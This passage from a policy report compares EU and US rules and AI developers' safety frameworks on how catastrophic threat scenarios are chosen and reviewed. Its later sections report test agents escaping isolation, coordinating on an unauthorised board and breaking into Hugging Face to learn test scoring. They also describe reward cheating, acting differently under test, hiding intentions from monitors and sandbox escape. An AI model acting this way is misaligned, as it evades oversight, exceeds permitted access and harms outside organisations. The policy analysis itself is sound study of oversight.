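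Andrš (2026), in *You Don't Have to Sell It to Be Bound by It*, argues that the Act may still cover models a company never releases. Article 55 gives this reading some support because it includes risks that stem from a model's development. Recital 97, part of the Act's explanatory preamble, also supports it. The recital exempts a company's own model when the company uses it for purely internal work that is not essential to a product or service for others and does not affect people's rights. A model that writes much of the code for a commercial chatbot might not qualify for this exemption. Under the recital, the relevant duties should also always apply to models with systemic risk. Courts can use a recital to help interpret an article, but not to override it.

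A memorandum by Apollo Research, an AI safety organisation, tests the arguments on both sides. It notes that California's law, unlike the EU's, expressly requires large developers to assess catastrophic risks from internal use.

If a developer plans to release a model in the EU, its duties may begin during training. A developer often knows in advance that it will pass the computing threshold, so it may have to notify the Commission before training ends. Signatories also promise to run simpler tests throughout development, and Virkkunen has defended the rules as covering a model's whole life cycle. But the Code requires the full assessment, including the search for risks and the scenarios, only before release and at later updates.

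The gap is widest for a model that a company uses only internally. A model report must describe how the company has used the released model to develop or supervise other models, and how its next models may differ. This gives the AI Office some view of the company's internal work. But if the narrower reading of the Act is correct, a company could use its most capable model internally for a year without having to show the office any scenarios for it.

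## US laws and bills: catastrophic risks defined by statute

American laws on frontier AI set the number of casualties or the amount of damage that makes a risk catastrophic, name a few ways a model could cause such harm, and leave each developer to work out the scenarios. California passed the first such law, and New York and Illinois followed. Congress has not passed one, but several federal proposals from 2026 build on California's approach and would add outside checks or a power to stop a model.

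### California's definition

California's SB 53, the Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, took effect on 1 January 2026. It covers models trained with more than 10²⁶ computing operations, ten times the level at which the EU presumes systemic risk. A catastrophic risk is a "foreseeable and material" risk that such a model will materially contribute to killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion of property damage, in a single incident. The model must contribute in one of three ways:

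- it gives expert-level help in making or releasing a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon;
- without meaningful human oversight, it carries out a cyberattack, or does something that would be murder, assault, extortion or theft if a person did it;
- it evades the control of its developer or user.

A developer with annual revenue above $500 million must publish a framework explaining how it decides whether a model could pose such a risk, and what it does in response. The developer chooses its own thresholds, and no state official has to approve them. California can fine a developer up to $1 million per violation, including for not following its own framework. Anthropic was the first major AI company to publish its framework, which covers cyberattacks, biological and nuclear threats, and loss of control, according to Bloomberg Government's *Anthropic Reveals California AI Safety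 Law Compliance Plan* (2025).

The law therefore specifies the harm a scenario must end in but few of the steps that lead to it. A biological weapon that kills more than 50 people could come from an amateur who grows a known virus or from a trained team that designs a new one. A developer could test only for the amateur scenario and still report that it had assessed biological weapons.

SB 53's three categories also leave gaps. If a criminal gang directs a model step by step through an attack on a power company, the attack falls outside the second category because the gang is providing human oversight, and outside the first because that category does not include cyber weapons. British offshore law avoids this kind of gap with a general category that does not specify a cause, but SB 53 has no such category.

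The word "foreseeable" matters for unlisted scenarios. Courts usually ask what a reasonable company would have foreseen, so a developer should gain nothing by refusing to look for dangers. A danger the company itself had calculated, like the Fukushima tsunami, would have a good chance of counting as foreseeable, but one that surprised most experts, like the Buncefield explosion, might not.

### What New York and Illinois add

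New York's RAISE Act takes effect on 1 January 2027. It gives developers 72 hours to report a serious safety incident, while California normally allows 15 days. It also creates an office in New York's Department of Financial Services to oversee developers.

Illinois's SB 315 requires independent audits. The other two laws do not, according to DLA Piper's *Unpacking the Great American AI Act* (2026). An audit can check whether a company did what its framework promised, or whether the framework was good enough. The difference matters for the choice of scenarios because a developer that never considered sabotage by its own model could still keep every promise in its framework.

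More demanding state bills have failed. *Toward a Federal Framework*, a comparison by the Washington research centre CSIS, finds that the bills that became law were modest and mirror what companies already do. These laws are therefore easy to comply with, but unlikely to make companies look for dangers they have so far ignored.

### Four federal proposals

Four proposals published between June and November 2026 differ on who would name the risks, who would check the developer's work and who could stop a model.

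| Proposal | Who names the risks | Who checks | Who can stop a model |
|---|---|---|---|
| FRONTIER Act | Congress, using a definition close to California's | Auditors, plus government-licensed verifiers for the largest developers | The Secretary of Commerce, temporarily |
| Anthropic's draft AEGIS Act | Congress, in a list of three | Evaluators registered with the Commerce Department | A federal judge, at the department's request |
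| OpenAI's blueprint | The federal framework, with priority for the most severe risks | A federal testing centre and independent auditors | Not the testing centre, which can only recommend changes |
| SAFE AI Act outline | Not stated in the sponsors' announcement | Outside reviewers | The government, in an emergency |

As their sponsors and the press have described them, none of these laws and bills would require a developer to get its list of threat scenarios approved before training or release.

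### The FRONTIER Act

In June, Representatives Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, released a discussion draft called the Great American AI Act. It became the *FRONTIER Act* (2026), H.R. 9925, which they introduced in the US House of Representatives on 23 July, according to Digital Policy Alert's *Frontier Risk Oversight, National Transparency, Independent Evaluation, and Reporting Act* (2026). In September, the bill was still before the House Energy and Commerce Committee, according to LegiScan's *US HB9925*.

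The bill keeps California's thresholds of 50 people and $1 billion but adds cyber weapons to the first category. The attack in the earlier example could count under the bill if a model gave the gang help that was not publicly available.

A new official, the Under Secretary of Commerce for AI Security, would have 180 days to write minimum requirements for developers' frameworks and would review them every year. The Under Secretary might be able to prescribe particular scenarios in these requirements, but the bill does not call for that. Developers would still identify the thresholds at which a capability becomes dangerous and decide whether to release the model or use it internally.

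The bill separates the two kinds of audit. A developer with revenue above $50 million and at least $1 billion of AI spending over three years would need an annual audit of whether it had followed its framework. Developers with revenue above $5 billion and at least $10 billion of such spending would also have to hire an "independent verification organisation" licensed by the government. This organisation would judge whether the framework is adequate and report at least every six months. Its review would cover models the developer uses only internally, which may fall outside the EU's rules.

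To get a licence, an organisation would have to submit the benchmarks, metrics and methods it planned to use, and the Under Secretary would have to find every element of the plan adequate. Panels of experts on particular catastrophic risks could advise on this decision. The government would approve the verifier's methods in advance, but not the developer's scenarios. NRC staff do something similar when they approve a method for selecting a reactor's accidents without approving the final list.

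Verifiers would have to judge a developer's safeguards adequate if the model's expected benefits outweigh its catastrophic risk, so a very useful model may be allowed to carry more risk. Suppose a model brings benefits worth $30 billion a year, and its listed scenarios carry a 1% yearly chance of a catastrophe costing $1 trillion. The expected loss is $10 billion a year, and the model passes. If scenarios missing from the list add another 3 percentage points, the expected loss rises to $40 billion, and the model fails. The bill does not require dollar figures, but any such comparison will be wrong if the list omits enough of the risk.

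Verifiers would have some reason to look for omissions. A verifier would lose its licence if a model it had verified turned out to have inadequate safeguards, unless it had identified the problem and the developer had not made the changes it recommended. It would also have to report within seven days of determining that new information or a new capability had invalidated an earlier favourable finding. Under the EU Code, the provider makes that judgement about its own case. However, the bill would protect licensed verifiers from lawsuits over a catastrophe except in cases of wilful misconduct, so their main incentive would be the threat of losing the licence.

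A developer would not have to wait for a verifier before releasing a model. A verifier that found an imminent catastrophic risk would have 72 hours to refer it to the Secretary of Commerce. The Secretary could then suspend the model's development, release or internal use for up to 45 days, without warning if the danger left no time to give it. A longer order would need written findings and would expire after 90 days unless the Secretary made new findings. The developer could request a hearing, at which the Secretary would have to justify the order.

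The government would learn about many events that it could not act on under this power. The LessWrong post *Congress moves at tech pace* points out that three of the bill's four kinds of reportable incident, such as a model escaping its developer's control, require no harm. Such reports could reveal a scenario missing from the developer's list before it hurt anyone. But they would make the list safer only if someone used them to revise it, which NISA failed to do with TEPCO's tsunami estimates.

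In return, states could no longer make their own rules requiring developers to disclose catastrophic risks, arrange audits or report incidents. The *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026) from Congresswoman Lori Trahan's office names the California, New York and Illinois laws as targets of this clause. In *Congress Should Do Something*, Bullock (2026) called the June draft the best federal framework yet proposed, but thought its broader override of state laws would make it do more harm than good.

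### Anthropic's draft and its enumerated risks

In June Anthropic (2026) published a policy framework that names four "enumerated risks": biological weapons, offensive cyber operations, loss of control, and automated research that could accelerate the other three. It would require developers to report every six months on "the threat models being tracked", how the model's capabilities relate to them, and the safeguards against each. An independent evaluator would see the unredacted report and publish a review. Outsiders could notice a missing scenario, but only after the developer had chosen its list.

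Anthropic later turned these ideas into a draft bill, the AEGIS Act, and sent it to members of Congress. Baker Botts' *Anthropic Proposes Its Own AI Safety Bill* (2026) describes it as an early, private draft. Politico obtained a copy, and Business Today's *Anthropic quietly pitches draft bill* summarises Politico's report. Under the draft, the government could block a model only if it posed a foreseeable and imminent danger of killing or severely injuring more than 50 people or causing more than $1 billion in damage. The danger would also have to come from a biological weapon, a cyberattack or a model evading its developer's control.

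Two hypothetical scenarios illustrate this definition. In one, a criminal tells an AI agent to extort money from hospitals and leaves it to run. An evaluator finds that the agent has broken into a software supplier serving 400 hospitals and could shut down their systems within days. If delayed treatment killed an average of 0.3 patients at each hospital, 120 people would die. In the other, hospitals use a model to recommend drug doses. The model makes the same error for patients with a certain kidney condition, and 80 of them are likely to die in the coming week.

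| Test in the draft | Attack on hospitals | Wrong drug doses |
|---|---|---|
| More than 50 deaths or severe injuries | Yes, about 120 | Yes, about 80 |
| Foreseeable and imminent | Yes | Yes |
| Biological weapon, cyberattack or loss of control | Yes, a cyberattack | No |

The government could therefore seek to stop the model in the first case but not in the second. One reason to treat the cases differently is that medical regulators and courts already deal with faulty products. But the draft would also bar every other federal agency from halting a model. Depending on the wording, a medical regulator might be able to act against the hospital product but not against the model inside it. According to these accounts of the draft, the list would also exclude a nerve gas attack, although California's law and the FRONTIER Act both cover chemical weapons.

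The requirement of imminence could exclude more. When a developer releases a model that could help an amateur make a biological weapon, nobody may know of an amateur who intends to try. The danger might still be imminent under the FRONTIER Act, which defines an imminent catastrophic risk as a "present or impending" one, so it may be enough that the risk exists now. A judge applying the AEGIS draft could more easily conclude that the danger is not imminent until someone starts planning an attack.

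Even in the hospital case, the procedure might be too slow to stop the attack. The evaluator would have up to 72 hours to inform the Commerce Department, which would then have to persuade a federal judge in Washington. Requiring a judge's approval does protect developers from arbitrary orders. For urgent cases, Anthropic's June framework suggested provisional measures that would need court approval within a set period.

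The News International's *What Anthropic's draft AI bill would let Washington block?* notes that the draft sets a high harm threshold and was written by a company it would regulate. An Anthropic spokesperson defended the proposals as "sensible policies", according to Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic's proposed AI safety bill*. The company's interest is a reason to examine the list of risks closely, but Anthropic did not invent the high threshold, since much of the draft's definition resembles California's.

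### OpenAI's blueprint

OpenAI published a proposal for a federal framework in June, which the blog thezvi quotes at length in *OpenAI Offers A New Policy Blueprint*. The proposal mainly addresses cyberattacks; chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear threats; loss of control; and AI that accelerates its own development. It would require the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), a testing body in the Commerce Department, to evaluate the most capable models. CAISI would recommend safeguards but would not "approve or block deployments".

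CAISI could still influence a developer's scenarios. If it tested every leading model for an attack that one company had overlooked, that company would learn of the gap. But the company could release its model anyway, and the blueprint doesn't make clear what penalty would follow. The blueprint calls for "meaningful accountability mechanisms", which thezvi considers too vague to rely on.

The Institute for Security and Technology's *MARKUP Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026) points out that the blueprint's evaluations and audits depend on methods that do not yet exist, which is a more basic difficulty. The other proposals have the same problem to some degree. Under the FRONTIER Act, for instance, verifiers would have to propose methods before they could get a licence, but neither a licence nor a deadline can guarantee that a good method exists.

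### The Jacobs, Maloy and Beyer outline

On 19 November 2026 Representatives Sara Jacobs (Democrat), Celeste Maloy (Republican) and Don Beyer (Democrat) released an outline of the SAFE AI Act. The bill would require safety frameworks, incident reports and outside checks of developers' work, according to *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation* (Office of Congresswoman Sara Jacobs, 2026). It would also include civil penalties and emergency authority to stop models that pose "a serious and immediate danger". States could set stricter rules, whereas the FRONTIER Act and the AEGIS draft would override some state rules.

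The announcement mentions neither safety cases nor any power for an agency to set their content. A safety framework describes how a company manages risk in general, so requiring one does not mean requiring a safety case for a particular system. Beyer said the sponsors were still seeking advice on the bill's text. If the bill lets an agency set standards for frameworks, the agency's power over threat scenarios will depend on how the bill describes those standards.

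The Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act, an older bill that Senators Josh Hawley and Richard Blumenthal introduced in 2025, comes closer to requiring approval before release. It would bar developers from deploying an advanced system until they had shown that it complied with an Energy Department testing programme. FedScoop's *Energy Department would host AI risk program under Senate bill* lists the dangers the programme would track, including loss of control, threats to critical infrastructure and "scheming behavior". This would give a federal agency considerable influence over which scenarios a developer had to address, even if the agency did not separately approve the developer's list.

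### The June 2026 order and the holds on two models

While Congress debated, President Trump signed Executive Order 14409 on 2 June 2026, setting up a voluntary programme for developers to give the government access to certain advanced models before release. HSF Kramer's *License to model* (2026) explains that the government may take up to 30 days to review a model and that the review concentrates on cyber capabilities and other national security concerns. The order states that it does not create a mandatory licence or permit. By late June the government had not published the standards it would apply or its definition of a covered model.

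Anthropic gave the government a preview of Fable 5, a version of its Mythos 5 model with extra safeguards, then released it to the public. Days later, on 12 June, the Commerce Department used its export control powers to bar foreign nationals from both models, citing reports that users could override Fable 5's safeguards and use it to create cyber threats. It gave Anthropic 90 minutes to comply. Anthropic had no way to give access only to American citizens, so it shut the models off worldwide. On 26 June the government let Anthropic give Mythos 5 to a small group of vetted users, and on 30 June lifted the controls.

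HSF Kramer calls this the first use of export controls to restrict foreign access to frontier AI models. Legion, a legal technology company with staff in Canada, sued the government over the loss of access. The same month, the press reported that the administration had asked OpenAI to release GPT-5.6 in stages, starting with a small group of approved organisations, while officials evaluated security concerns.

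### Approval without known requirements

Dean Ball, who worked on AI policy in the Trump White House, argued in Hyperdimensional's *What Should Be Done* that the voluntary programme had become an involuntary approval system. His main complaint was that nobody, including the administration, knew what a developer had to do to get approval. He predicted that without a safety standard, officials would refuse every request for a general release. He said the essay did not represent OpenAI's views.

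A standard might not help much either. Ball doubted that the administration had enough technical staff to write a good one, and expected that any standard it published could be out of date within months. He also thought the government might keep it secret, because the order relies on classified testing. Every week of delay would use up part of the few months in which a new model earns most of its money. Ball accepts that the dangers are real and that the government has to address them, though he has wider objections to licensing.

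The administration, by contrast, presents the programme as voluntary and as a way to balance American leadership in AI with the protection of critical infrastructure. On this view, the order against Fable 5 responded to a specific weakness in a model already on the market, and the request to OpenAI allowed time to examine specific concerns. The White House had also been sceptical of any approach that imposed strict requirements on AI companies, according to Axios' *What's inside the House draft bill to regulate AI* (2026).

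Both accounts fit part of the record. Anthropic released Fable 5 without a permit, as the order allows, and the restrictions ended after 18 days, so Ball's prediction that officials would always say no was too pessimistic. But Anthropic had cooperated with the government before the release and still lost the right to serve its foreign customers with 90 minutes' notice. After that, another developer would have found it hard to treat a request from the same government as optional. The next developer also could not tell from the lifting of the restrictions which attacks its safeguards would have to withstand.

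The NRC tells operators of American nuclear plants the secret details of the design basis threat, but a developer facing the June programme had no list of threats, public or secret.

The FRONTIER Act would address some of this. It would make the Secretary of Commerce's emergency orders the only way for any federal official, including the President, to restrict a model because of an imminent catastrophic risk. Officials might still use export controls for another reason, such as keeping a model from a foreign rival, so the bill would not necessarily have prevented the hold on Fable 5. Unless the danger was too urgent, the Secretary would have to warn the developer and give it a chance to fix the problem before suspending a model. Any order would have to state the conditions for lifting it. The developer would then know what it had to fix, but only after the government had objected to that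 model.

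## AI developers' own threat scenarios and the Hugging Face break-in

AI developers still choose most of their own threat scenarios, within the broad categories that European and American laws name. The second version of Meta's *Advanced AI Scaling Framework* explains in detail how Meta does this. It lists eight catastrophic outcomes across cybersecurity, chemical and biological weapons, and loss of control, along with twelve threat scenarios that could lead to them.

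### From an outcome to a test

Meta begins with the outcomes it wants to prevent, because it expects these to change less than the abilities of its models. An outcome must meet four criteria:

- Meta can trace a path to the outcome and simulate at least one threat scenario along it ("plausible").
- The harm would be large, devastating and potentially irreversible ("catastrophic").
- Without general-purpose AI, nobody could cause it today on that scale, with those skills or at that cost ("net new").
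- The harm would be immediate, or nobody could feasibly undo it ("instantaneous or irremediable").

Meta's staff then hold workshops to develop threat scenarios for each outcome, and include outside experts when Meta thinks they are relevant. For each scenario, they identify the capabilities a model would need. The table gives one example from each area.

| Outcome | Threat scenario | Capability to test for |
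|---|---|---|
| Cyberattacks with mass casualties or heavy financial loss become easier or cheaper | A model substantially helps to compromise an organisation with typical security | Planning and carrying out a whole attack without detection |
| People of low or moderate skill gain access to known medium-impact weapons | A small group learns enough science for complex chemical or biological work | Graduate-level knowledge, explained so that a non-expert can use it |
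| The developer can no longer monitor a model in operation | The model disables or corrupts the monitoring | Recognising that monitoring exists and interfering with it |

For the cyberattack scenario, Meta starts with simple hacking exercises, each with one target and few defences, and gives the model ten attempts at each. If the model solves fewer than 75% of the exercises in every category within ten attempts, Meta rates the risk as moderate or lower and does no further tests for this scenario. A model that succeeds in about 13% of independent attempts has a 75% chance of succeeding at least once in ten (1 − 0.87¹⁰ ≈ 0.75), so a model that usually fails can still trigger further testing.

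The next exercises are more realistic, such as a simulated company network with standard defences. Until the model has completed them, Meta provisionally rates it as high risk and does not deploy it. Meta would confirm the rating if, for example, the model carried out a complete attack on such a network at least once in ten attempts without setting off an alert. A developer that relied on this test alone could miss a model whose attacks succeed but set off alerts, and such attacks can do damage before anyone responds.

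Meta gives each model one of three ratings before accounting for safeguards. A high rating means deploying the model could substantially contribute to a listed scenario, so before deployment Meta must add safeguards and check that they reduce the risk to moderate. A critical rating applies if continued development could contribute to a scenario, or if deployment would make one possible and no safeguard could prevent it in that setting. Meta then continues development only if the risk is within acceptable levels.

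Two executives, the Chief AI Officer and the Director of Alignment and Risk, assign the rating. Either can also decide whether the safeguards are good enough for deployment.

### What Meta's criteria exclude

Each of the four criteria has a practical purpose, but each also removes some dangers from the list. Meta cannot test for a scenario it cannot simulate, but a danger that is hard to simulate may still be serious. TEPCO put off acting on its highest tsunami estimate partly because it lacked an accepted model of the earthquake. Meta reduces this problem by also naming some outcomes that it cannot measure without more research. It uses other safety programmes to deal with harms that develop gradually or can be partly undone.

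Meta admits in a footnote that it cannot claim to have anticipated every threat scenario. It also withholds the detailed steps of each scenario for security reasons. Outsiders can therefore see that Meta considered an attack on a company network, but they cannot judge how much the entry covers because they don't know which specific attacks Meta imagined.

Meta argues that many paths to catastrophe from loss of control involve the failure of the same control mechanisms. Instead of trying to list every catastrophe, it concentrates on two of these mechanisms: evaluating a model before deployment and monitoring it afterwards. ONR uses similar reasoning when it asks nuclear operators to prepare for a few severe conditions that many accidents could produce. But Meta's definition of control also includes being able to contain a model and shut it down, and it currently measures neither.

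Meta reviews the framework at least once a year and can add or remove outcomes and scenarios on its own. It has already made one useful addition this way, loss of control, which the first version, published in February 2025, did not cover.

### How the other developers choose

OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* sets out the company's own priorities, while its *Frontier Governance Framework* explains how the company complies with California's law and the EU Code of Practice.

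OpenAI's *Our updated Preparedness Framework* (2025) used almost the same criteria as Meta's to decide which capabilities to prioritize, but also explicitly required that the risk be measurable. Biological and chemical, cybersecurity and AI self-improvement capabilities qualified. OpenAI put several others into "research categories" while it worked on threat scenarios and tests for them. These included acting independently for long periods, undermining safeguards, and deliberately underperforming in tests.

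In the same update, OpenAI removed persuasion from the framework and chose to handle it through rules on political use of its products and investigations of misuse. But the EU Code requires developers to assess harmful manipulation, and the *Frontier Governance Framework* lists it among four risk categories that match the Code's. A prescribed list can therefore return a risk to a company's framework after the company has decided to handle it elsewhere.

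Restoring the name does not guarantee much analysis. OpenAI describes its work on manipulation as exploratory and publishes no risk tiers for it, although the Code calls for measurable tiers for each of the four risks. The published framework is a summary, so the version for regulators may contain more. OpenAI argues that monitoring after release is a better defence against influence campaigns than testing a model beforehand. This is reasonable for campaigns that depend on many accounts, but the public may be exposed to a model before OpenAI knows how persuasive it is.

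Anthropic has a Responsible Scaling Policy in addition to the framework it published under California's law. For models that could automate AI research, the policy's 2025 version, as quoted in *All the lab's AI safety plans*, required "an affirmative case" that identified the "most immediate and relevant risks" from misaligned goals and explained how Anthropic had reduced them. This is close to a safety case, but Anthropic decided which risks were most relevant. In February 2026 the company rewrote the policy around safety roadmaps and risk reports. Semafor reported that it also dropped a promise to pause development if its safeguards were inadequate. A developer that can change its own framework can therefore change both which dangers it considers and what happens when a model is dangerous.

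Google DeepMind's September 2025 framework covers misuse for weapons, cyberattacks and manipulation, as well as models that accelerate AI research or resist human control. When a model reaches an alert threshold, company bodies such as the AGI Safety Council review and approve the response, according to *All the lab's AI safety plans*.

The companies all consult outside experts but make the final decision themselves. OpenAI, for example, takes feedback "where appropriate" from academics, industry bodies, the US government and the European Commission. METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies*, an early comparison of three developers, found that all three intended to explore oversight by third parties or boards, and that all could revise their policies as they learned more. Being able to make revisions helps developers respond quickly to new dangers, but it also lets them drop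 a risk from the list when it becomes inconvenient.

The Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that campaigns on the dangers of AI, graded seven developers in its *AI Safety Index* of July 2025. Only Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind reported substantial tests for dangerous capabilities linked to large-scale harm, such as biological or cyber terrorism. One reviewer found that even these three usually failed to explain how a test related to the risk it was meant to measure. Without that explanation, an outsider cannot tell which scenario a good score rules out. Meta's second framework partly addresses this criticism, at least for cyberattacks.

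### The break-in

Between 11 and 13 July 2026, OpenAI agents being tested on their hacking skills broke into the model-sharing platform Hugging Face. An agent is an AI system that carries out tasks over many steps, using tools such as a web browser or code editor. Hugging Face disclosed the attack on 16 July. On 20 July, OpenAI found that its agents were probably responsible and moved to contain them, according to its August technical report.

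METR investigated independently and published its findings on 26 August. About 1,200 agents that should have been isolated had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files on an unauthorised message board, and about 700 had joined the attack. METR concluded that the agents seemed to have attacked mainly to learn how the test was scored, rather than to steal the answers.

OpenAI concluded that it could not rely on isolation alone to control highly capable models, according to IT之家's *OpenAI 自曝模型失控险情*. The company rebuilt its research systems with several layers of separation and disconnected the training environments of its most advanced models from the live internet.

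Like OpenAI's models, models from Anthropic and Meta had gained access to real organisations during tests, according to eWeek's *OpenAI Overhauls AI Safety Controls as Models Reach ‘Critical’ Cyber Threshold*. Anthropic disclosed on 30 July that three of its models had breached three organisations in badly configured tests dating back to April. The Hugging Face attack was over by then, so OpenAI could not have learned from Anthropic's announcement in time. The British fuel industry had less excuse before Buncefield, because similar explosions abroad were already on record.

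In November California sued OpenAI. ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms* reports that the state's attorney general, Rob Bonta, described the break-in as one of 80 incidents that showed a "loss of control". No court has tested that claim yet. If there is a reliable record of that many incidents, a reviewer could count how many matched a scenario OpenAI had already written down. This would be a much better test of OpenAI's list than the absence of a catastrophe. Nuclear regulators can't test their scenarios this way because they have too few accidents to count.

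### Which scenarios covered it

Several entries in the published frameworks come close to the break-in, but none describes it well.

| Framework | Closest entry | Difference from the break-in |
|---|---|---|
| Meta, second version | A model helps compromise a typical organisation | The harm must include mass casualties or heavy financial loss |
| Meta, second version | A model disables or evades monitoring | Escaping a test environment is a failure of containment, even if monitoring works |
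| OpenAI, *Preparedness Framework* (2025) | Undermining safeguards | Only a research category, with threat scenarios still in development |
| OpenAI, *Frontier Governance Framework* | A model evades its developer's controls | Mainly covers released models, and most loss-of-control tiers are exploratory |

OpenAI's list named the general danger. The company must also have considered that the agents might reach outside systems, because it had tried to isolate them. But none of its published scenarios combined the elements of the actual event, in which hundreds of agents cooperated without permission and attacked an outside company during a test. OpenAI's description of cyber offence gives malicious people as its main example, while the break-in began with agents pursuing a test score.

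The *Preparedness Framework* also tied many of its protections to release. OpenAI required safeguards before deployment for a model with "High" capability, and during development as well for one with "Critical" capability. OpenAI did not rate any model Critical for cyberattacks until 1 September, seven weeks after the break-in. A developer can therefore identify the right scenario but start protecting against it too late.

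How likely OpenAI thought such an escape was is harder to establish, because its frameworks sort models by capability and do not give the chance of an escape during testing. The size of the test may have made intuition misleading. Suppose each agent independently has a one in 1,000 chance of trying to attack an outside system. With 1,200 agents, the chance that at least one tries is

1 − 0.999¹²⁰⁰ ≈ 70%

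The real agents could exchange messages, so one agent's discovery could become an instruction for hundreds of others. Tests on single agents would not have shown this.

The clearest failure was in the safeguards. Isolation did not work, and OpenAI took a week after the attack ended to trace it to its own agents. Three Mile Island is the closest parallel among the nuclear cases, because that kind of accident was also listed but poorly analysed. Checking only that "loss of control" was listed would have done little to prevent the break-in. A reviewer would have needed to ask when the danger began, how many agents were involved, and what would happen if isolation failed.

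OpenAI had found other gaps through internal use. On 20 July, the day it traced the attack, it published *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026), which describes a model trained to work on difficult tasks for long periods. During limited internal use, the model failed in ways that the existing tests had not captured. OpenAI paused access, built new tests from what it had learned, and added monitoring that follows a whole sequence of actions before restoring limited access. This is a sound way to extend a list of threat scenarios, provided the first failure is small enough to learn from.

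### Safety cases before training

On 28 September OpenAI published guidelines on safety cases for reinforcement learning, the stage of training in which a model attempts tasks and receives rewards for success. OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* says that structured safety documents should be required before any frontier training run of this kind continues. It calls full safety cases an "aspirational north star", because each new level of capability brings complex behaviour that is hard to predict.

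The guidelines came after another escape on 20 September, when a model in training got past network restrictions and gained limited access to the internet. OpenAI stopped training and testing its most capable models for 11 days, IT之家 reports.

The safety documents should cover three kinds of protection: training the model to behave as intended, containing it, and monitoring it. The Indian Express' *How OpenAI plans to make training AI models safer* describes several threats that these address:

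- The model cheats to obtain a reward, and training then reinforces the cheating.
- It recognises that it is in a test and behaves differently.
- It learns to hide its intentions in the step-by-step reasoning that monitors read.
- It escapes from the sandbox, the restricted environment in which it runs.

These threats come from the model and the training process. The guidelines do not cover internal or external deployment, so a training safety case does not have to show that the finished model would refuse to help a terrorist. OpenAI has to address that scenario elsewhere.

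In *OpenAI发布AI训练安全准则*, 卜 describes how OpenAI would review a safety case. The training team writes the case, then someone from another team writes a dissent report covering any flaws and giving an independent view of the risk. The training team must reply. Senior leaders, including a head or vice-president of research, the head of safety and the chief scientist, then review the case, and any one of them can veto the training run. The leader responsible for the run is accountable for the safety case, and OpenAI would consider this in performance reviews.

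The dissent report directly addresses the kind of confirmation bias that Leveson criticised, since at least one person is assigned to argue against the case. The vetoes also prevent the head of research from outvoting the head of safety. However, all the reviewers work for OpenAI, which loses money whenever a training run stops. An employee may judge technical details very well but find it hard to tell senior colleagues that something is missing from the whole case.

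Internal oversight bodies, such as the board's Safety and Security Committee, can read the case, and auditors must have enough access to check it. If someone discovers a problem that might invalidate the case, OpenAI should be ready to pause every affected run. A run should also pause automatically if nobody acknowledges a priority alert in time. These triggers are stronger than a yearly review because they work during training, and the automatic pause doesn't depend on a manager deciding that the alert is important.

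The list of threats remains a weak point. In *Astra 6.1 Pulled As Insufficiently Aligned*, thezvi notes that the guidelines include an item on "residual risk completeness" but still worries about "the enumeration pattern", presumably the practice of naming known risks and answering each one. According to 卜, the monitoring should reliably catch known kinds of bad behaviour, but this leaves open what happens with unknown kinds. Containment can help with those, because a strong barrier does not depend on predicting why a model would try to cross it.

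thezvi considers the guidelines far better than current practice, but doubts that following all of them would amount to a safety case for a sufficiently advanced model. He would give vetoes to the board and to technical staff too. He also wants OpenAI to count an attempted escape as an incident even when the safeguards stop it. Counting attempts would give the company far more evidence about its list, in the same way that near misses help regulators to find problems before an accident.

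### Reviews at each stage

OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk*, published on 18 November, divides a model's life into research, internal deployment and external deployment. A model must pass a safety review before it advances from one stage to the next. The company describes different dangers and protections at each stage:

| Stage | Main danger | Main protection |
|---|---|---|
| Research | The model gets out of its test or training environment | Layered sandboxes without live internet access |
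| Internal deployment | It bypasses security limits, leaks data or sends sensitive information to an unauthorised destination | Tests of its behaviour, system safeguards and live monitoring |
| External deployment | People misuse it, or it misbehaves, on a large scale | Safeguards that block harmful use, plus monitoring |

This arrangement corrects a weakness that the break-in exposed, because OpenAI now treats a model as possibly dangerous during research, before any customer uses it. Separating internal from external use also makes sense because employees may give a model access to the company's code, messages and infrastructure, which an ordinary customer cannot do.

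OpenAI has also built a "control room" that can stop research models from producing further output within 35 seconds of an order, according to IT之家. This would have shortened the July attack only if someone had noticed it, so monitoring is at least as important as the ability to stop the models. eWeek puts the extra computing needed for closer supervision during development at 20%.

Under OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework*, an internal Safety Advisory Group recommends safeguards, the company's leadership accepts or rejects its advice, and the board's Safety and Security Committee oversees the decision. No outside body has to approve the threats that OpenAI's reviews cover.

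### Outside assessors

On 16 November OpenAI signed agreements with four organisations that will examine its models and safeguards from inside the company. According to ITPro, Apollo Research will check whether models could secretly work against their developers, METR will assess behaviour and monitoring in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run, Goodfire will analyse models internally during training, and Transluce will examine what OpenAI's own tests of behaviour are missing. Transluce's task is the closest of the four to a check for completeness.

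Apollo's assignment shows how the choice of claims shapes an assessment. Its six-person team has four months to assess four claims: that training did not encourage models to subvert controls, that demanding tests do not provoke subversion, that models have not attempted it during internal use, and that monitors could detect the reasoning behind it. If Apollo confirmed all four, OpenAI would have good evidence about deliberate subversion, but much less about agents that cause damage through carelessness or a person who uses a model to plan an attack.

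Apollo will publish two reports, which must explain their limits and any questions Apollo could not assess. According to thezvi's *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, OpenAI can ask Apollo to remove confidential evidence, but not to remove a finding merely because it is unfavourable. Apollo can explain how any removals affect its conclusions. These terms partly protect readers from a selective report, but they do not require OpenAI to add a scenario.

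Some researchers think the access is too narrow. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, had promised outside evaluators "employee-level" access in September. In HeadTopics' *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough*, Sydney Von Arx, founder of the AI safety research group Nightingale, objects that only two of the four organisations seem free to talk to employees and that none can read the company's internal messages. She points out that employees can often tell an assessor what it has missed.

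OpenAI replies that no standards yet exist for such assessments and that it expects to deepen the relationships. Assessors can also ask to speak to employees not on the approved list. The company has a legitimate interest in protecting trade secrets, but its messages could show which dangers staff had raised and managers had set aside. Investigators needed that sort of evidence to find out what had happened to TEPCO's tsunami estimates.

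### The planned Standards Authority for Frontier AI

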